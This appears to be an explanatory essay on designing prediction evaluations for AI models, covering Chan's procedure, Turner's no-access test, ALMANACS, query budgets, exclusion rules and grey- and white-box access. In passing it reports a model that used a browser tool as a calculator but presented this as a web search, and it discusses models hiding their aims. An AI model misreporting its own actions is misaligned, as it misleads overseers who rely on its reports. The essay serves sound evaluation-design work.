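# Limiting a forecaster's queries to the AI model whose behaviour it must predict

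## What a prediction evaluation is and why access to the model matters

A prediction evaluation tests how well somebody understands an AI model. One party forecasts what the model will do on inputs it has not yet received, and another party runs the model on those inputs and scores the forecast. Companies and regulators must decide whether to release a model before they can see how it behaves in most of the situations it will meet, and the test can help them judge whose expectations to trust. But a good score is weak evidence of understanding if the forecaster could get the answers by querying the model. Its meaning therefore depends on which inputs the forecaster may try on the model, and how many times.

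Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant, and a regulator wants to know whether the assistant will help people break into computer systems. The company has already given the assistant 500 requests for such help, mostly short ones in English, and got usable help on 50 of them. The regulator writes 200 new requests of the same kind but more varied. Some are in other languages, some are framed as fiction, and some come late in a long conversation. For each new request, the company must predict, yes or no, whether the assistant will give usable help. In this example, the assistant is the target model, the AI model whose behaviour someone has to predict. The company is the forecaster. The regulator is the administrator, which sets the rules, holds the new requests and scores the predictions. The 200 new requests are the test inputs.

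Suppose the company gets 170 of the 200 right. It may have worked out what makes the assistant give way, which would count in the company's favour. But it could have produced the same answers by slightly rewording each request, giving the new version to the assistant and copying down what happened.

### Chan's procedure

The set-up comes from Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the research blog of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Chan starts from ordinary model evaluations, which test for a particular capability, such as giving useful instructions for building a weapon, or a particular tendency, such as gender bias in rating job applications. Users will put a released model in far more situations than these tests cover, so it matters how well the results generalise to the model's behaviour after release. Chan reasons that a developer who cannot predict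 the results of one more batch of evaluations probably cannot predict the model's behaviour in the real world either.

Chan's worked example assumes a hypothetical licensing regime in which developers of certain high-risk models need a regulator's approval before release. The developer submits the model and its initial evaluations (the 500 requests in the case above). The regulator uses these to build test evaluations, which may use a wider variety of inputs but stay within the same category of task. The regulator then puts the developer in a controlled, monitored environment where it cannot run the test evaluations on the model, and gives it a detailed description of them. For each one, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed, yes or no. Chan lets either side run the test evaluations afterwards, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer runs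 them, the regulator has to make sure it does not bias the results towards its own predictions.

Chan treats a score not much better than chance, close to 50 percent on yes/no questions, as evidence of poor understanding. The regulator might then ask for more evaluations, attach conditions such as stricter monitoring, or block release until the developer predicts better. But a developer can score well above 50 percent with little understanding. If the assistant in the example gives usable help on 60 of the 200 test inputs, a developer that writes "no" 200 times scores 70 percent knowing only that the assistant usually refuses. Chan also suggests requiring the developer to predict more accurately than a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it. This standard handles the problem better, because the control group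 would probably also write "no" most of the time and the developer would have to beat its score.

Predicting "no" when the assistant helps an intruder is worse than a false alarm, and a regulator could penalise it more heavily. Chan notes that this would push developers to overstate what their models can do. As partial remedies, he suggests grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

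### The limits he lists, and the setting he leaves open

Chan wants the forecaster to succeed only through insight into how the model generalises, and he lists ways to prevent it from succeeding in other ways. Some restrict what the forecaster knows. The administrator can give only a high-level description of the test evaluations, describe only some of them, or share fewer of the initial results. Others limit how much the forecaster may interact with the model, how long it has, and how much computing power it may use for the prediction.

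He also warns that the limits must not be so strict that accurate prediction becomes impossible even for a model that people understand well. A test that everybody fails is as uninformative as one that everybody passes. If the regulator in the example told the company only that the test held "200 requests about computer intrusion", nobody could predict which requests would succeed, and a company that understood its assistant very well would score no better than one that did not.

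Chan does not say how tight the limits should be. He calls this an open question and proposes that developers experiment on themselves, where the stakes are low, by varying the time, information or computing power available. The lack of detail matters most for limits on interaction with the model. His example bars the developer from running the test evaluations but gives it a detailed description of them, and a ban on the exact test inputs does not cover close variants or heavier use of the model. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), researchers queried a reasoning model many times, then trained a forecaster, initialised from the same model, on the recorded behaviour. The forecaster learned both of the forecasting tasks they set. A developer with unrestricted access could do the same and submit the forecaster's answers as its own.

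### A stricter version: no runs at all

In 2023 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a prediction test that allows no access to the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Under Turner's rules, the government supplies a few hundred varied prompts, new ones for each attempt, and the developer must state the model's next-token probabilities on them without running the model. Given an unfinished sentence, the developer might have to say that the most likely next token is "unlocked", with a probability of 0.04, and the second most likely is "achieved", with 0.015. The developer may use another AI system only if the developer can predict that system's outputs to the same standard.

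Turner allows a fixed amount of error in the logarithm of the probabilities, averaged over the prompts, possibly with more weight on the prompts that matter most for safety. If the model's true probability is 0.04, a forecast of 0.02 or 0.08 is off by ln 2, or about 0.69. Chan's developer instead has to give one correct yes-or-no answer per test.

Turner conceded that his test might be too hard to pass, which is the situation Chan warns about. He thought that passing it even for a toy model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would probably take serious effort and a research breakthrough. Turner would have welcomed a long halt to new frontier models, but he shared the worry that developers might fail the test even if they understood their model deeply. He gave this as one reason for not lobbying to put the test into force as it stood. He first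 offered the test as sufficient grounds for deploying a model, soon came to treat it as one check among several, and in 2024 withdrew his endorsement. He withdrew it because he had stopped believing that models trained only to predict text would come to hide their real aims, not because of the access rules.

A workable test for today's models probably lies between a total ban on queries and Chan's unspecified restriction. Describing the options requires four terms. A query is any use of the target model that returns information about its behaviour. An exclusion rule forbids queries on inputs that are within a stated distance of the test inputs or share a stated category with them. A query budget is the maximum number of queries the forecaster may make, counted in a stated unit. A query log is the complete record of queries and answers, kept by someone other than the forecaster. In the running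 case, the regulator might forbid the company from asking the assistant for help with computer intrusion, allow it a fixed number of other requests, and route all of them through a server the regulator controls.

### Why not simply run more tests?

Chan raises an objection to his own argument. A developer who doubts that its evaluations generalise could run a wider range of them and skip the predictions. If the new results also look safe, perhaps the developer can trust the model, even if some results were surprising.

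He replies that real-world conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all. The test inputs in a prediction evaluation stand in for the situations that nobody can test in advance. The administrator can run these inputs to grade the forecasts, but the forecaster must treat them as inputs it cannot run.

Even large tests of a model can miss rare failures. One OpenAI method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave is to have it answer large numbers of past conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a run of a million, but a service that handles a hundred million conversations would encounter it about ten times. New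 kinds of failure are also hard to catch, because a developer may have no test for them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

More testing of a familiar kind can also fail in principle. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a small formal example in which two accounts of how an AI system represents its surroundings both fit everything an observer has seen it do. The accounts imply different choices once someone intervenes to fix one variable at a given value, and no amount of further observation under the old conditions would have told them apart. This is a problem for relying on more evaluations, but it is equally a problem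 for a forecaster who has only extrapolated from past behaviour. Researchers dispute whether a forecaster's success on inputs that can be run carries over to inputs that cannot. Chan's reply seems right for rare and unfamiliar situations, but the developer should simply run the situations of concern when they are few and cheap to test.

He has a second doubt, that accuracy may hardly vary from one forecaster to another. If everyone predicts badly, testing each developer separately is a waste of effort. The evidence so far comes from AI systems and statistical methods, not from developers under examination, but it suggests that prediction is possible and that accuracy does vary:

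- Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate benchmark scores from a redacted description of the task, with no sight of the test items, and found moderate accuracy.
- A system described in Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* forecast whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed at particular tasks, with about 88 percent accuracy.
- Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared 15 prediction methods on nine behavioural evaluations. Models that predicted their own behaviour from a bare description of the situation did barely better than nothing, with an average correlation of 0.04 between predicted and measured rates. When they saw the exact test items, the figure rose to 0.24.

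The last comparison is directly relevant to Chan's question of how much limits on information change what a forecaster can achieve. In that study, showing the forecaster the actual items helped, but not a great deal.

### Has anyone run one?

Public sources up to November 2026 contain no example of a laboratory, regulator or institute putting a developer through Chan's procedure, though an unpublicised trial, or one described only in a government testing institute's papers, could have been missed. Official schemes examine the model but not the developer's expectations of it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August on a voluntary American framework that tests models' hacking abilities. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial tests of the most capable general-purpose models, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Anthropic's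 2025 safety policy did provide for forecasts of whether a model would cross a danger threshold before the next round of testing, but *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes them as informal.

Researchers have built small prediction evaluations for other purposes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes one in which a monitoring method sees only a user's prompt and answers a multiple-choice question about the model's reply, such as whether it will open a joke with a greeting or go straight to the set-up. The correct answer then comes from sampling the model. The forecaster here is monitoring software, so the test doesn't measure how well a developer understands the model.

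The closest thing at a large laboratory is the OpenAI method already mentioned. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used that frequency as their forecast for the period after release. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures, although the forecasts included a software change made after the model's release.

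The results were mixed. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is respectable for rates this low. But on the comparison the team had registered in advance, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. In the 11 categories where rates changed by half or more, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8. The worst miss was for cases where the model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

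A laboratory has good reason to want such forecasts before a release. But they would not count as a prediction evaluation in Chan's sense, because each forecast comes from running a large batch of queries on conversations much like those later used to check it. A team could run the same software and get the same numbers without any idea why the model misbehaves.

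## How queries near the test inputs replace understanding

If a forecaster can query the target model on inputs similar to the test inputs, it can assume that the test answers will resemble the answers it observed. This is called interpolation, and it is easier than working out how the model behaves because it doesn't require a theory of the model. How well it works depends on how close the queried inputs are to the test inputs and how abruptly the model's behaviour changes between them.

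### A test with countable distances

The requests in the regulator's test are free text, so nobody can say exactly how far apart two of them are. Suppose the regulator instead builds its test from one template with five slots: "[Someone] wants help to [do something] to [a system], gives [a reason], and asks for [a kind of answer]. Do you help?" Each slot takes one of 15 phrases. The first might hold "a student" or "a hired security tester", and the third "a home router" or "a hospital server".

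The form produces 15^5 = 759,375 questions. The regulator picks 50 of them as test inputs, and for each one the company must forecast the probability that the assistant answers Yes. The distance between two questions is the number of slots in which they differ. For example, if two questions differ only in that one asks about a home router and the other about a hospital server, the distance is one.

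The crudest way to interpolate is to copy the assistant's answer to a nearly identical question. The company changes one phrase in a test question, asks the assistant the new version and submits the resulting probability as its forecast. If it has enough queries, it can ask several variants of the test question and average the resulting probabilities. Some will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

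With more recorded answers, the company can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes related surrogates, called assessors, which predict whether a language model will succeed at a task. One version uses a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs are 18 ratings of the task's demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

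A surrogate may need surprisingly few queries. Suppose each phrase pushes the assistant towards Yes or No by a fixed amount, whatever the other four slots contain. The company picks one question as a reference, then replaces each of its five phrases in turn with each of the 14 alternatives. That takes 1 + 5 × 14 = 71 queries. Adding up the measured pushes then gives the answers to all 759,375 questions. (To keep the totals between 0 and 1, the company would add them as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No.)

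If a company finds that the phrase "a hired security tester" pushes its assistant strongly towards Yes, it has learned something about the assistant. But its 71 numbers don't cover phrases it never tried or requests that don't fit the form, and they don't explain why the phrase has this effect.

### How close a copied answer must be

Suppose that changing one slot never moves the assistant's probability of Yes by more than 0.1. Take a question three slots away from a test input and turn it into the test input one slot at a time. Each change moves the probability by at most 0.1, so the three together move it by at most 0.3. In general, if p(x) is the probability of Yes on question x, and d(x, y) is the number of slots in which x and y differ, then

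|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ 0.1 × d(x, y)

| Slots changed | Questions at this distance from a test input | Largest error from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 27,440 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 192,080 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 537,824 | 0.5 |

The guarantee soon loses its value. Two questions differ in at most five slots, so under this assumption all the probabilities lie within a range of 0.5. Someone who knew the middle of that range could forecast it every time and be off by at most 0.25, which is a smaller maximum error than copying from a question three slots away can guarantee.

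*Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) derives a related bound for systems that translate questions into database commands using a similar worked example. The bound gives a minimum accuracy that depends partly on the fill distance, which is the greatest distance from any question in a subject area to the nearest example.

Suppose the regulator sets a query budget of 500 and forbids only the 50 test inputs themselves. If the company knows the test inputs, it can change one phrase in each, ask the assistant the 50 altered questions, and get every forecast to within 0.1. The other 450 queries can cover nine more neighbours of each test input. Although 500 queries cover less than 0.07 percent of the possible questions, the budget alone gives no protection once the company knows the test inputs.

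The company needs to know the test inputs to aim its queries. If it had to choose 500 questions at random before seeing the test, it could expect to observe a question one slot away from only about 2 of the 50 test inputs. The nearest observed question would be two slots away for about 35 of them and three slots away for the rest.

The figure of 50 also assumes that each query returns a probability. If each query returns only a Yes or No, one run per neighbour is weak evidence. Running each of the 50 neighbours ten times would use the whole budget and estimate each probability with a standard error of up to 0.16. These estimates would be rough, but good enough to distinguish questions the assistant nearly always helps with from those it nearly always refuses.

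Allowing some queries is reasonable, because a careful researcher would also change one phrase at a time to find out what makes the assistant give way. But a company that used its 50 neighbours to work out a rule can submit the same forecasts, and so get the same score, as one that only wrote down 50 numbers. Only the first company has any basis for a forecast when a request is unlike anything that has been tried.

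### ALMANACS

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed the *ALMANACS* benchmark with this problem in mind, and the five-slot form above copies its structure. The name stands for Anticipating Language Model Answers in Non-objective And Complex Scenarios. They wanted to compare methods of explaining language models by checking whether the explanations help someone predict a model's answers to new questions.

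The benchmark covers 12 topics related to safety, including harmful requests, power seeking and hiring decisions. Each topic has 15 templates, which are scenarios of several sentences that end in a yes/no question. Each template has five slots, with 15 possible phrases per slot. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the slots determine who the patients are and what might follow from saving them. The questions have no objectively right answer. If they were calculus problems, a forecaster could predict a competent model's answers by solving them, without knowing anything about the model.

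Each template supplies 500 training questions, whose answers the forecaster may see, and 50 test questions. Mills and colleagues put only some of the phrases in the training questions. The test questions contain new combinations of those phrases, as well as phrases that never occur in training. They chose this split because, they say, a forecaster can predict behaviour within a known distribution by interpolating, without understanding the model's reasoning. The shift between training and test is meant to reward forecasters who can extrapolate. The 71-query surrogate, for example, would fail on questions with new phrases because it has no number for a phrase that nobody tried.

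The shift made prediction harder. Mills and colleagues set aside some questions that followed the training pattern, and a simple surrogate predicted the answers to these significantly better than the answers to the test questions.

Mills and colleagues also chose templates for difficulty. GPT-4 wrote several hundred per topic. They dropped those on which the target model's answers hardly varied, fitted the same simple surrogate to the rest, and kept the 15 per topic on which the surrogate did worst.

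The surrogate was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a question and converts the total into a probability. Its features came from an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Mills and colleagues compared it with three cruder methods: always giving the average training answer, copying the nearest training question's answer, and averaging the nearest three. They also gave GPT-4 the ten nearest training questions with their answers and had it make forecasts. In some runs they added four kinds of explanation: a similar question with a clearly different answer, the target model's own account of its reasoning, and two types of list showing which words had mattered most.

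They scored the forecasts mainly by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast. If the true probability of Yes is p and the forecast is q, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). When the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.09. A forecast of 0.99 is slightly closer to 0.8 but has a divergence of 0.43, because the divergence rises steeply when a forecast is nearly certain and the true probability is not.

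The two target models were small open ones, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl with 3 billion parameters and vicuna-7b-v1.3 with 7 billion. The mean divergences over all topics were:

| Forecasting method | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b-v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average training answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average of three nearest | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
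| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples and explanations | 0.09–0.10 | 0.08–0.10 |

Logistic regression scored within 0.01 of GPT-4 on both models, even though Mills and colleagues had chosen the templates on which logistic regression did worst. On harmful requests, the topic closest to the regulator's, it did better than GPT-4 on the smaller model (0.08 against 0.11) and worse on the larger one (0.14 against 0.11). So a forecaster could come close to the best scores on this benchmark by using a standard statistical method, without explaining why either model answered as it did.

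GPT-4 also worked from the ten nearest answers, so its score is not a benchmark for understanding either. The explanations might have supplied some understanding, but they improved the mean score by at most 0.01. A separate check with an artificial target model showed that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Ten people also made forecasts for some of the questions from the same material. The explanations gave them no clear overall benefit, and GPT-4 predicted better than they did on almost every topic tested.

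Copying a single neighbour did badly, and on the smaller model it scored worse than giving the same average answer every time. This is partly due to the scoring rule. By mean absolute error, copying was slightly better than the average (0.20 against 0.21), which suggests that some of its predictions were very confident but wrong.

But the nearest neighbours in ALMANACS were not as close to the test questions as the company's 50 hand-placed queries are to the test inputs. The forecaster could not choose which 500 answers it saw. A test question with unfamiliar phrases differed from every training question at least in the slots those phrases filled. The templates had also been selected for difficulty. So the poor result for copying does not justify letting a forecaster place its own queries next to the test inputs.

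### What language models do with neighbouring answers

A company today would probably give a language model the recorded answers and ask it for forecasts. The forecasts might come with fluent reasons, but studies of other prediction tasks suggest that the language model would still rely heavily on interpolating between the recorded answers.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested language models on sorting texts into categories. The models did better when they saw the category definitions and the labelled texts most similar to the one being sorted than when they saw the definitions alone. For one model, Mistral, a plain vote among the labels of those texts recovered 74 to 75 percent of the improvement on one dataset and 88 to 93 percent on another.

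*Beyond the Vote* (2026) made a similar comparison on 19 tabular datasets. Where the eight nearest rows mostly agreed, language models added almost nothing to a distance-weighted vote. Where the rows disagreed and were also among the most distant fifth, all four models did worse than the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 percentage points. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that a language model behaves much like a classifier based on distance to known examples when the data has only two features, and that it performs worse as the number of features grows.

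These models were predicting labels, not another model's behaviour, so the percentages may not apply to forecasting behaviour. Still, a regulator should not treat forecasts as evidence of insight just because a language model produced them.

### When interpolation fails

The limit of 0.1 per slot is an assumption about the assistant, and real models break it. One template in ALMANACS concerns a scientist whose life-saving medicine has a serious drawback. The target model's probability of Yes was 0.814 on one version of the question and 0.114 on a similar version. Two questions from the same template differ in at most five slots, so under the assumption their probabilities could differ by at most 0.5. The actual gap was 0.70, so at least one phrase moved the probability by 0.14 or more.

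Some changes to a question reverse the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A forecaster who copied the first answer to predict the second would have been wrong, as would one who believed the explanation, but one who suspected that the model was sparing the women would have been right both times.

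Rare triggers cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant almost always refuses, but helps whenever three particular phrases occur together. That combination appears in 225 of the 759,375 questions, so a company that asked 500 random questions would have about an 86 percent chance of never seeing it. If one of the 225 is a test input, 70 questions differ from it in a single slot. Of these, 42 lack one of the three phrases and get a refusal, so copying the result from a random neighbour gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

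A prompt near the test input can also look safe by luck. If the assistant gives harmful help in one run out of 20, all ten runs of a ten-run test will be harmless about 60 percent of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) investigates whether relationships among prompts can be used to identify which apparently safe prompts would fail if run more often.

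Simple surrogates have particular trouble when conditions interact. For example, claiming to be a hired security tester might make the assistant more likely to help when the system is a home router but less likely when it is a hospital server. A surrogate that assigns the claim one fixed effect will average the two and get both cases wrong. More flexible surrogates can represent the interaction, but they need enough recorded answers from both cases.

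In all these cases, a forecaster who knows the rule can predict better than one who has only seen the model's answers to nearby inputs. A regulator could fill its test with such cases, but the test might then be so hard that nobody passes, which is the other problem Chan describes.

### How accuracy falls with distance

The most direct measurements come from models that forecast their own performance. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the average correlation between forecasts and actual accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics held out of the training set.

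The average combined subjects with very different results. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 on arithmetic, where the test category lay between the training categories in difficulty, but 0.81 on medicine, where the test topics were new. Yax and colleagues then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions. The forecasts followed the model's real accuracy near the training data, but further away they increasingly followed how strongly the model favoured one answer, right or wrong. Forecasts based on this preference wrongly predict success on questions where a model reliably picks the same wrong answer.

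Yax and colleagues call the success on nearby inputs a form of "implicit contamination", and compare it to an outside observer learning a model's habits from examples. The correlation with distance was clear but loose, at 0.49. The models were small and were forecasting their own behaviour, so a company forecasting a large assistant might see a different pattern.

The setup in Mayne and colleagues' study is closer to the company's position, because one model forecasts another and distance is the number of attributes that differ between questions. They used 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of them about people described by a few attributes, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The forecaster saw a target model's answer to one question in a pair and had to predict its answer to the other. In most datasets, the two questions differed in at most two attributes. Across 18 target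 models, average accuracy ranged from 64 to 75 percent, and from 70 to 82 percent when the forecaster also saw the target model's explanation of its first answer.

Without the explanation, forecasters too often predicted that the target model would change its known answer. They predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the forecaster.

For one target model, Mayne and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to one, three and five attributes changed. Explanations removed a smaller share of errors as that limit rose, so they were most useful where copying is also easiest. They may not help at all on other kinds of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that untrained models' explanations did not help any of five forecasting models.

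Surrogates show a similar weakness away from their data. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) fitted them to the recorded results of 41 language models on a large set of exam-style questions. Most did little better or worse than chance at predicting which new questions from the same set a model would get right. The best reached about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and results were lower on a different benchmark. The new questions were a random sample, and nobody had chosen a query close to each one. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) found that an image classifier was most likely to be wrong on inputs far from anything that had shaped it.

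A regulator cannot use these results to set a safe distance between queries and test inputs. Yax and colleagues measured distance between embeddings, while Mayne and colleagues counted changed attributes, and there is no way to convert one measure into the other. How quickly answers become less useful as queries get further from the test inputs also depends on the target model and the kind of question, so the regulator would have to measure this for the specific assistant it is evaluating.

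## Deciding what counts as a query and when the test is revealed

Before setting a distance or a budget, the regulator has to decide which uses of the assistant count as queries and whether the company sees the test inputs before or after its last query. Both decisions affect what the regulator can conclude from a good score.

### Four access regimes

The strictest regime allows no queries, as in Turner's test. A forecaster who does well under it must have a theory of the model or useful knowledge from elsewhere, such as experience with similar assistants. But the regime is hard to apply to a developer that built the assistant and has used it for months, because a ban that starts on the day of the test only stops further queries. The regime makes more sense for outsiders, such as an academic group that has never used the assistant.

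In a second regime, the administrator gives the forecaster a fixed set of transcripts and nothing else from the model. Mills and colleagues used this arrangement in ALMANACS. The administrator knows exactly what evidence the forecaster had, and can give several forecasters the same evidence so their scores are comparable. A good score shows that the forecaster can generalise from those transcripts, though if the test inputs resemble them, the forecaster may only be interpolating. But the forecaster cannot experiment. For example, if no transcript shows a hired security tester asking about a hospital server, the forecaster can't try that prompt on the model.

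Explanations given to the forecaster with the transcripts can undo the restriction on queries. In ALMANACS, the method that generates the explanations may query the target model and look inside it, even though the forecaster may not. Mills and colleagues point out that a trivial method could copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the explanation, which would allow perfect simulation with very little comprehension. They also withhold explanations of the test inputs, because these could reveal the answers.

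In a third regime, the administrator lets the forecaster query freely but ends the queries before revealing the test inputs. The forecaster cannot then score well by changing one phrase in each test question and copying the assistant's answer, because it doesn't know the test questions while it can still query. It could still score well by using a surrogate.

The fourth regime lets queries continue after the reveal, except on inputs that an exclusion rule forbids. The company can form a hypothesis about a particular test input and check it on less similar inputs, which is how a researcher would normally work. But if the rule still allows queries on inputs close enough to be useful, the company can copy the model's answers to them, so how much a good score shows depends on how well the rule excludes such inputs.

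Chan's worked example could fit either of the last two regimes, because he doesn't say whether the developer may keep running other inputs once it has the description of the test.

The regulator could also combine the two approaches. It could collect one set of forecasts as soon as it reveals the test inputs, let the company resume its queries under an exclusion rule, and then collect a second set. The difference between the scores would show how much the extra queries improved the forecasts.

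### What late disclosure prevents

Suppose the company gets 500 queries on the five-slot form and has to use them before it sees the 50 test inputs. It picks its questions at random. Counting the test input itself, 71 of the 759,375 possible questions lie within one slot of a given test input, so the chance that at least one query lands among them is

1 − (1 − 71/759,375)^500 ≈ 0.05

There are 2,031 questions within two slots of a test input, and the same formula gives 0.74. Revealing the test inputs late therefore stops the company from aiming queries at them, but about three-quarters of the test inputs will still have a query within two slots by chance.

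Planning the queries carefully would hardly improve the first figure. Each query has 71 questions within one slot of it, so 500 queries can cover at most 35,500 questions, or 4.7 percent of the form. Neighbours two slots away are of little use to a forecaster who only copies answers. Under the earlier limit of 0.1 per slot, copying from them guarantees an error of at most 0.2, which is little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the middle of the range.

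A bigger worry is that the company could build a surrogate for the assistant before the reveal. In 500 random queries, each phrase appears about 33 times. If each phrase shifts the assistant's answer by a fixed amount and each query returns a probability, those queries are almost certainly enough to work out every shift, and so to forecast any question on the form.

Late disclosure also works only if the company can't guess what the test inputs will contain. Suppose the regulator announces in advance that all the test inputs concern hospital servers. The company will put "a hospital server" in every query and vary only the other four slots. If it also knows that the person asking is always a student, it has only three slots to vary.

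| What the company knows before it queries | Questions the test could contain | Chance of a query within one slot of a test input | Chance within two slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form only | 759,375 | 5% | 74% |
| One phrase that all the test inputs share | 50,625 | 43% | over 99.9% |
| Two phrases that they all share | 3,375 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The regulator should therefore treat a general description of the test as a partial reveal. If the forecaster gets even Chan's high-level description while it can still query, a single shared phrase makes close neighbours far more likely. The regulator could give the description after the last query. If it must give it earlier, it should assume the company will aim at whatever the description mentions.

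The regulator could avoid chance neighbours by choosing the test inputs after the company's last query and skipping any that lie too close to one. About 199,000 questions would be more than two slots from all 500 random queries, which is plenty for a test of 50. But a company that knows about this filter can use it to keep a weakness out of the test. If it asks about hospital servers in all 500 queries, nearly every possible hospital-server question will lie within two slots of a query, and the test will never mention hospital servers. The regulator can prevent this by drawing the test inputs before the queries start and keeping them sealed, but then it has to accept some close neighbours.

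### What a single call can reveal

Querying a model ordinarily means sending it text and reading its reply. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term black-box access when an evaluator can do this through an interface but cannot inspect anything inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two deeper levels. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples.

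Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to have more of this access because it helps them find dangerous capabilities they would otherwise miss. In a prediction evaluation, the forecaster can use the same access to get the answers without understanding the model, so the definition of a query has to cover all three levels.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so ten answers to one request should count as ten queries, even if the company asks for them in a single call. The company learns more from each query if it can also read the reasoning the model writes before answering, so the regulator should decide in advance whether to show that text.

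A call that returns token probabilities can give as much information as many sampled answers. If the assistant says Yes half the time, the company needs 100 sampled answers to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.05, but a single call that returns the probability of Yes gives it directly. When the regulator sets the query budget, it should either withhold token probabilities or count a call that returns them as more than one sampled answer.

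A company can also learn about an answer that the assistant never gives. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple statistical model can use them to predict what will follow. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested this on 444 programming tasks. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each task, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether its first attempt would pass the tests. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the activations reached 0.88, against 0.66 for predictions from prompt length alone.

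Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) had similar success with factual questions in *No Answer Needed*. Their predictor, trained on general trivia, also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, where it beat the model's own stated confidence. If the regulator's rule covered only answers, the company could feed all 50 test inputs to the assistant, stop it before the first word, and claim that it had made no queries.

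The activations can even come from a model other than the target. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained predictors to forecast the average activations during an answer from the activations produced while reading the prompt. The forecasts kept some information about whether the answer would show behaviours such as deception. Forecasts of Qwen3.5's and Gemma 4's activations were only slightly less accurate when based on activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, than when based on each model's own.

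The company could collect the assistant's answers before the reveal, train a predictor on them, and then run a model other than the assistant on the test inputs. That last step is not a query, because it doesn't use the assistant. Turner would have allowed other AI systems only if the developer could predict them to the same standard. A milder rule would let the company use other models but count the assistant's answers used to train the predictor toward the query limit.

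### Questions about a test input

The company might also ask the assistant about a test question instead of asking it directly. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, showed how much such questions can reveal. They recorded a language model's answer to a question, then asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it could explain its answer or thought the answer was correct, and noted the probability of "yes" each time. Using questions for which they knew whether the model had been right, they fitted a linear predictor of correctness. It takes a weighted sum of these probabilities and the model's confidence before and after it saw its own answer.

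They used the same measure of success as the programming study. On two sets of open-ended factual questions, the predictor scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for three Llama 3 models, while a predictor that used the models' activations scored only 0.65 to 0.71. The method did less well on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, scoring 0.68 to 0.71 on the same questions. It was close to guesswork on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where its scores for the five models ranged from 0.53 to 0.62.

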